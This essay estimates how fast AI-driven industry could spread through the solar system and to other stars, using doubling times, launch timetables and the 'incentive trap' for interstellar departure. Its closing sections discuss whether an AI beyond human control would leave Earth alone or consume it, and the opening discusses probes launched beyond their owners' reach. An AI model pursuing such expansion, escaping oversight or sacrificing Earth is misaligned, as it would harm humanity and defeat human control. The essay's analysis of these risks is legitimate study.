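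If the copies have the same non-indexical goals, they may hardly need a central authority. They could spread across the galaxy and pursue the same end with no contact for thousands of years. They would act as one agent where their shared plan applied but separately when they met something new, so whether to call them one agent is partly a matter of definition. The weak point is the assumption that their goals stay the same, which nobody has tested in an AI that learns alone for even a few years.

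A probe's speed also affects how much control its owners can keep over it. Suppose a colony at Proxima Centauri launches a probe at 0.1c towards a star 5 light-years farther from Earth. The trip takes 50 years. Earth learns of the launch after 4.25 years, and its order to turn back can reach the destination about 13.5 years after the launch, well before the probe arrives. At 0.99c, the probe would arrive after about five years, more than eight years ahead of the order. Owners who insist on keeping control would have to send slow probes or none, but a group willing to lose control could launch at any speed without waiting for a reply.

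## Estimating how fast AI could expand beyond Earth

Launching a probe to another star takes an enormous amount of power, so the date of the first launch depends largely on how fast industry beyond Earth grows. Factories can help build more factories, so their growth compounds. The simplest way to measure compound growth is to count doublings.

### Counting doublings

The number of doublings between two sizes is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

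doublings = log₂(final size ÷ starting size).

A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, and 2^10 is 1,024, so growing from 1 gigawatt to 1 terawatt takes about 10 doublings. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 3.8 × 10^17 gigawatts, so growing from 1 gigawatt to the Sun's full output takes about 58 doublings.

| Final size, starting from 1 gigawatt | Doublings | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years |
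|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terawatt | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humanity's energy use, 20 terawatts | 14 | 14 months | 14 years | 70 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 27 | 2.3 years | 27 years | 135 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 59 | 5 years | 59 years | 295 years |

The starting size has little effect on the time needed. An industry that began with 1 megawatt instead of 1 gigawatt would need only 10 more doublings. The doubling time matters much more, because the total time is proportional to it. Most of the growth comes at the end. An industry that doubled every year and reached the Sun's whole output after 59 years would be using only about a thousandth of it after 49.

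### A timetable in four stages

The next table starts from the beginning of 2027. Its masses and travel times come from the earlier calculations, but its flight rates, landing dates and doubling times are assumptions.

| Stage | Binding limit | Fast case | Date | Slow case | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt in orbit | rocket flights | 10,000 tonnes, 100 flights in 2029 | 2030 | 20,000 tonnes, 40 flights a year from 2033 | 2038 |
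| As much AI computing in orbit as on Earth, at 1 terawatt each | flights, including replacements | 10 doublings of 1 year | 2040 | 10 doublings of 5 years | 2088 |
| Self-sustaining industry off Earth | closure, above all for chips | equipment lands in 2032, then six generations of 2 years | 2044 | equipment lands in 2045, then six generations of 10 years | 2105 |
| First arrival at another star | launch energy, then travel time | 18 doublings of 1 year, 1 year of launching, 42 years at 0.1c | 2105 | 8 doublings of 5 years, 1 year of launching, 424 years at 0.01c | 2570 |

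Both cases for the first gigawatt assume 100 tonnes per flight, about twice what Starship has delivered so far. The slow case uses 40 flights a year because satellites last about five years, and with fewer flights the oldest would fail before the fleet reached a gigawatt.

The date of the second stage also depends on growth on Earth, because orbital computing has to catch up with computing on the ground. The fast case assumes that AI data centres on the ground draw 50 gigawatts at the start of 2027 and double every three years, which brings them to a terawatt in 2040. Orbital computing catches up only because it doubles three times as fast. In the last year before it catches up, it would grow by 500 gigawatts, which means launching 5 million tonnes on about 140 flights a day. A terawatt is about eight times what the million satellites Starmind is licensed for could supply at 120 kilowatts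 each. In the slow case, data centres on the ground level off at a terawatt. Orbital computing would never catch up if they kept growing at the same rate as it does.

Both dates for self-sustaining industry assume it reaches full closure in the sixth generation of equipment, as in the lunar model by Metzger and colleagues. The fast case uses the model's two years per generation, and the slow case uses the ten years that slower 3D printers would imply. This is the least certain stage because nobody knows how to make chips with a small factory, and even the slow case could easily be too fast.

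For the last stage, the cargo is a 500-tonne self-copying factory with Armstrong and Sandberg's braking rocket. At 0.1c, its launch mass is 6,300 tonnes, and the launcher needs 181 terawatts for one year. An industry that starts at 1 gigawatt needs 18 doublings to produce that much power. At 0.01c, the launcher needs 183 gigawatts, which the industry reaches after 8 doublings. A 30-gram replicator travelling at 0.5c would need 26 terawatts. If such a replicator can be built and industry grows as in the fast case, it could leave in 2060 and arrive in about 2069.

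### The industrial explosion

Published estimates of doubling times mostly concern Earth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid, lasting increase in the rate of industrial growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that labour limits growth today, because a country that doubled its number of factories wouldn't have enough workers to run them all. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled work, the factories could make their own workforce, and output might double every few years or even every few months.

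In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, then robots to build more robots, and finally machines to assemble products atom by atom. It also presents a case for doubling times as short as a week.

The most detailed estimate is in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. He assumed that robots and computers replaced the workers, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it used everything it made to grow. The method, which the mathematician John von Neumann devised, finds the highest rate at which all industries can expand together without running short of any input.

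With the production methods of 2017, the economy would double about once a year. Even with the time needed to build factories, the doubling time would be well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half of its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the doubling time, because they account for a small share of total output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

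Growth would be slower at first, because the economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years for its first doubling and two for the next.

Binder has also examined how much faster a better design could grow. His series of posts, *The AI industrial explosion*, considers a system's energy payback time, which is how long the system takes to produce the energy used to make it. In an example from *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its payback time is ten days. An industry that ran on such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if making panels were its only use of energy.

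Utility-scale solar panels today take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Most of their mass helps them survive outdoors for decades, which is wasteful in an industry that doubles every few weeks, so Binder designed a thin system that lasts one year. With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, it generates the energy needed to make it in about ten days. Allowing for its factories and construction delays, it could double in 16 days. Energy therefore need not limit growth to one doubling a year. This estimate is little help in judging how fast we could make more robots and chips, whose long supply chains Binder found much harder to estimate.

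Forethought and Binder both cite living things as evidence that copying can be faster still. Fruit flies, for example, can double their numbers in days. Commenters on *The industrial explosion*, an earlier Forethought essay, disagreed about what this implies. One questioned treating biology as an upper limit on copying speed, since evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator. But fruit flies don't make steel or computer chips, so it isn't clear that their doubling time sets either an upper or a lower limit.

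Even if industry could double every year on Earth, it might not on the Moon. Binder's tables describe an economy that already makes nearly everything it uses, with mines, roads and thousands of suppliers in place. Industry on the Moon would start without most of these, and its growth would depend on deliveries from Earth until it had its own.

### Bottlenecks and institutions

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu had already assessed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder answers several of them. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. He considers mineral shortages a minor problem because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output.

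These answers concern what is possible once automation is complete. Getting there may take much longer. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current production, or five doublings, and Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit. A note above a reposted copy of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but finds that he has shown "very little about its likelihood".

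Institutions may limit the speed of expansion even where factories could build faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI seriously as a transformative technology but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They treat this bottleneck as a starting point and ask how researchers and regulators could make trials faster.

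Launch permits are a similar case. Regulators now allow about 145 Starship flights a year, and that limit would stop the fast case for the second stage within a few years unless they raised it. Debris rules, spectrum licences and objections from astronomers would also matter more as the fleet grew.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow growth but doubts it can stop it. A country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours, so he expects that "someone would say yes". Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* summarises his view as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His argument is weaker for orbit than for factories, because very few countries or companies have heavy reusable rockets, and governments can easily find and shut down launch sites. It is stronger for an established lunar industry, which would have few inspectors and no neighbours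 to object. Institutions are therefore most likely to set the pace in the first two stages, with physical limits becoming more important later.

### What faster research could shorten

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects AI systems to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft" within a year or two of taking over AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this forecast and argues that people have studied how capable AI may become but have rarely worked out how hard particular machines are to build. It suggests choosing a machine, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the AI would need to build it. It identifies only one public example of this approach, Binder's work on solar power.

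AI could help most with design, by searching for lighter radiators, better engines and ways to make chips from fewer elements. It could also control the robots in a factory without people. Making chips and running the factory without people are the main obstacles to closure, so better AI could bring the third stage forward more than any other.

AI research would have less effect on building and testing. A good design may wait a long time for someone to build it. Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and the first rocket got there 41 years later. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new AI model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years, and they expect better technology to shorten both. But some tests have to run for as long as the machine must last. Engineers can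 speed up ageing with heat and radiation, but they can't be certain that a pump will work for 42 years until one has. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Making a factory run unattended for decades is closer to the open-ended kind.

Research cannot change the speed of light or the 26 months between launch windows to Mars. It could shorten a journey only by producing a faster craft. If AI cut the total time before launch in the fast case by 90%, the probe would leave in 2030 instead of 2063, but at 0.1c it would still not arrive until 2073. At 0.99c it would arrive in 2035, and further research could shorten that journey by at most a few weeks.

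### When to leave for another star

A probe that leaves early may arrive after a faster one that leaves later. In the slow case of the timetable, the probe departs in 2146 at 0.01c and arrives in 2570. If industry kept doubling every five years, the probe's owners could launch the same cargo at 0.1c in 2196, and it would arrive in 2238. The earlier launch makes sense only if the owners expect no faster craft for more than 300 years.

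Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the incentive trap, because each generation of travellers has a reason to leave the trip to the next. He shows that there is a best time to go. The total time until arrival is

total = waiting time + distance ÷ speed at departure.

Waiting another year to launch shortens the trip, because the craft will be faster. This brings the arrival forward only while the trip is long enough to shorten by more than the year spent waiting. If speed grows by a fraction g each year, the best time to leave is when the trip would take 1 ÷ g years, which is 1.44 times the doubling time of speed.

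Kennedy's example is a six-light-year journey to Barnard's Star with growth of 1.4 per cent a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that the travellers should leave in about 635 years and that the trip would take 145 years. These figures fit a craft that would need 12,000 years today and whose speed doubles every century. Its speed would grow by 0.7 per cent a year and its energy by 1.4 per cent, since energy rises with the square of speed.

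| Leave after | Trip takes | Arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 12,000 years | 12,000 years |
| 300 years | 1,500 years | 1,800 years |
| 500 years | 375 years | 875 years |
| 635 years | 147 years | 782 years |
| 800 years | 47 years | 847 years |
| 1,000 years | 12 years | 1,012 years |

Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) gives the shortest total as 712 years. The difference may come from applying the 1.4 per cent to speed itself, which would shorten the trip to 72 years.

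The article also describes later work by the astronomer René Heller, who drew a growth curve from a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about 1 metre per second, to Voyager 1 at 17 km per second. Speed doubles every 15 years on this curve. By the same rule, travellers should leave once the trip takes about 22 years, which for Proxima Centauri means a speed of roughly 0.2c. The curve is a poor basis for a forecast because, as readers of the article pointed out, horses were already faster than the locomotive, and Voyager dates from the 1970s, so the record for leaving the solar system has not improved in decades.

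Kennedy argued that waiting for a breakthrough is irrational because growth comes from many fields at once, so one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate. AI that automated research in every field would be an exception, because it could raise the overall rate. If speed doubled every year, owners following the rule would wait until the trip took 1.4 years. No craft could make the trip that quickly, so they would instead wait until their craft were close to the highest practical speed. Once craft could travel at 0.2c, waiting more than 17 years for a faster one could not lead to an earlier arrival, because even travelling at the speed of light would shorten the trip by only 17 years.

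The calculation also assumes that only arriving first matters. An AI probe could build a receiver on arrival and download newer software from home, so an old probe would be less outdated than a ship of human settlers. But the old probe would still be too late if a faster one had already claimed the system.

### Reasons to expand and reasons to stay

These calculations do not show that anyone would want to expand beyond Earth. Earth has the nearest materials, the existing factories and most of the customers. Computing in orbit currently looks more expensive than on the ground, and AIs that think quickly may prefer to stay close together to avoid delays from the speed of light. Growth therefore starts on Earth, and space becomes attractive when something on Earth runs short.

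Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold (17 doublings) on energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold (30 doublings) if all of the Sun's energy were captured from space. On their figures, a company that wanted only more computing would not need to go to space for energy until after the first 17 doublings.

Other limits would come sooner. A 100,000-fold increase from the assumed 50 gigawatts would bring AI computing to 5,000 terawatts, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year. Solar panels that averaged 44 watts per square metre, day and night, would have to cover 114 million square kilometres to supply that much power, about three-quarters of Earth's land. Nuclear plants would take far less space, but their heat would add about 10 watts per square metre across the whole planet, more than twice the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide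 in the air. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more extreme example, in which fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

People would object long before then, and a company that cannot get a permit to build on the ground may pay extra to put its computers in orbit. So political opposition is more likely than a physical shortage to be the first thing that pushes computing into space.

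A second motive for expanding is to claim territory before others do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Russia used a temporary advantage in military technology to increase its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and kept most of it through later upheavals. A company or country that reached the best lunar sites or asteroids first could also turn a short lead into a lasting one. If industrial output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the output of a rival. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to settle one could keep it indefinitely.

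This motive depends partly on law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it doesn't settle who may use the best sites or own what they mine. Clear rules would make a race less rewarding. Without agreed rules, even a group with no use for more computing would have a reason to expand, to prevent a rival from getting there first.

### Would a powerful AI leave Earth alone?

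Some people expect that an AI beyond human control would leave Earth, because machines need no air or water and space has far more energy and material. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted resources would have little reason to fight over the planet.

Critics reply that an AI could send factories to the Moon while it continued mining and building on Earth. People know that asteroids hold huge amounts of metal, but they still dig mines in Australia because it is nearer. Better technology would make mining cheaper on Earth as well as in space. The AI could also make Earth uninhabitable without intending any harm, by producing waste heat and covering land with solar panels.

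The critics also argue that Earth would help the AI start sooner. An industry that began with humanity's 20 terawatts of power would be 14 doublings ahead of one that began on the Moon with a single gigawatt. That lead would be 14 years if industry doubled every year, or just over a year if it doubled every month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, similarly said in a follow-up interview on the podcast *Bankless* that an AI could colonise the universe "slightly earlier" if it used the energy on Earth's surface.

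Burning all the living matter on land would give an AI only about as much energy as a week of sunlight there, which weakens one version of this argument. *But why would the AI kill us* suggests that an indifferent AI might burn the biosphere for energy, and estimates from memory that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight. That is roughly right for land, where living matter averages about 130 megajoules per square metre and sunlight delivers about 17 a day. Earth's factories, power plants and open land would be worth much more to the AI than this energy.

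An AI expanding into space would lose little in the long run by sparing Earth. Once an industry used the Sun's whole output, letting sunlight through to Earth would reduce its power by less than half a billionth. If the industry was still doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about a fiftieth of a second. The loss would be greatest at the beginning, when all industry is on Earth. Even then, an AI could use a small part of Earth to launch its first factories and leave the rest to people, though its expansion would start somewhat more slowly.

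An AI might not spare Earth even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. The same share of a $100 billion fortune is about $45, and billionaires don't usually give $45 to every stranger who could use it. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would have to care about people only very slightly to spare them, but he thinks that making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely. Others suggest that an AI might preserve life on Earth out of curiosity, because living things hold information from billions of years of evolution that it could not easily recreate. But it might lose interest once it had learned enough, or study living things in harmful ways.

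The physical limits support only part of each side's case. Under these limits, an AI could expand without destroying Earth, and sparing Earth would delay its expansion somewhat at the start and hardly at all later. Whether it would accept that delay depends on its goals, which cannot be inferred from the physical limits.

### Common errors in estimates

SpaceX's licence for a million computing satellites only sets a maximum, and how many reach orbit will depend on the number of flights. Many estimates wrongly treat the number of satellites licensed as the number that will be deployed.

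Another mistake is to estimate how soon AI could expand from the energy required, without considering how much power is available. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accelerating 10 billion probes of 1 kg each to 0.99c would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The calculated figure is about 14 seconds, but an industry with a terawatt of power would need 174 million years to supply the same energy. Supplying it in 14 seconds would require surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture its full output, which is 49 doublings beyond a terawatt.

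Growth within the solar system can be fast even though travel between stars is slow. Light travels from the Sun to Earth in eight minutes, and a factory on the Moon can double without waiting for anything from another star. An industry that started at 1 gigawatt and doubled every year would match the Sun's whole output after about 59 years. A probe launched at 0.1c in year 18 would reach Proxima Centauri in about year 61.
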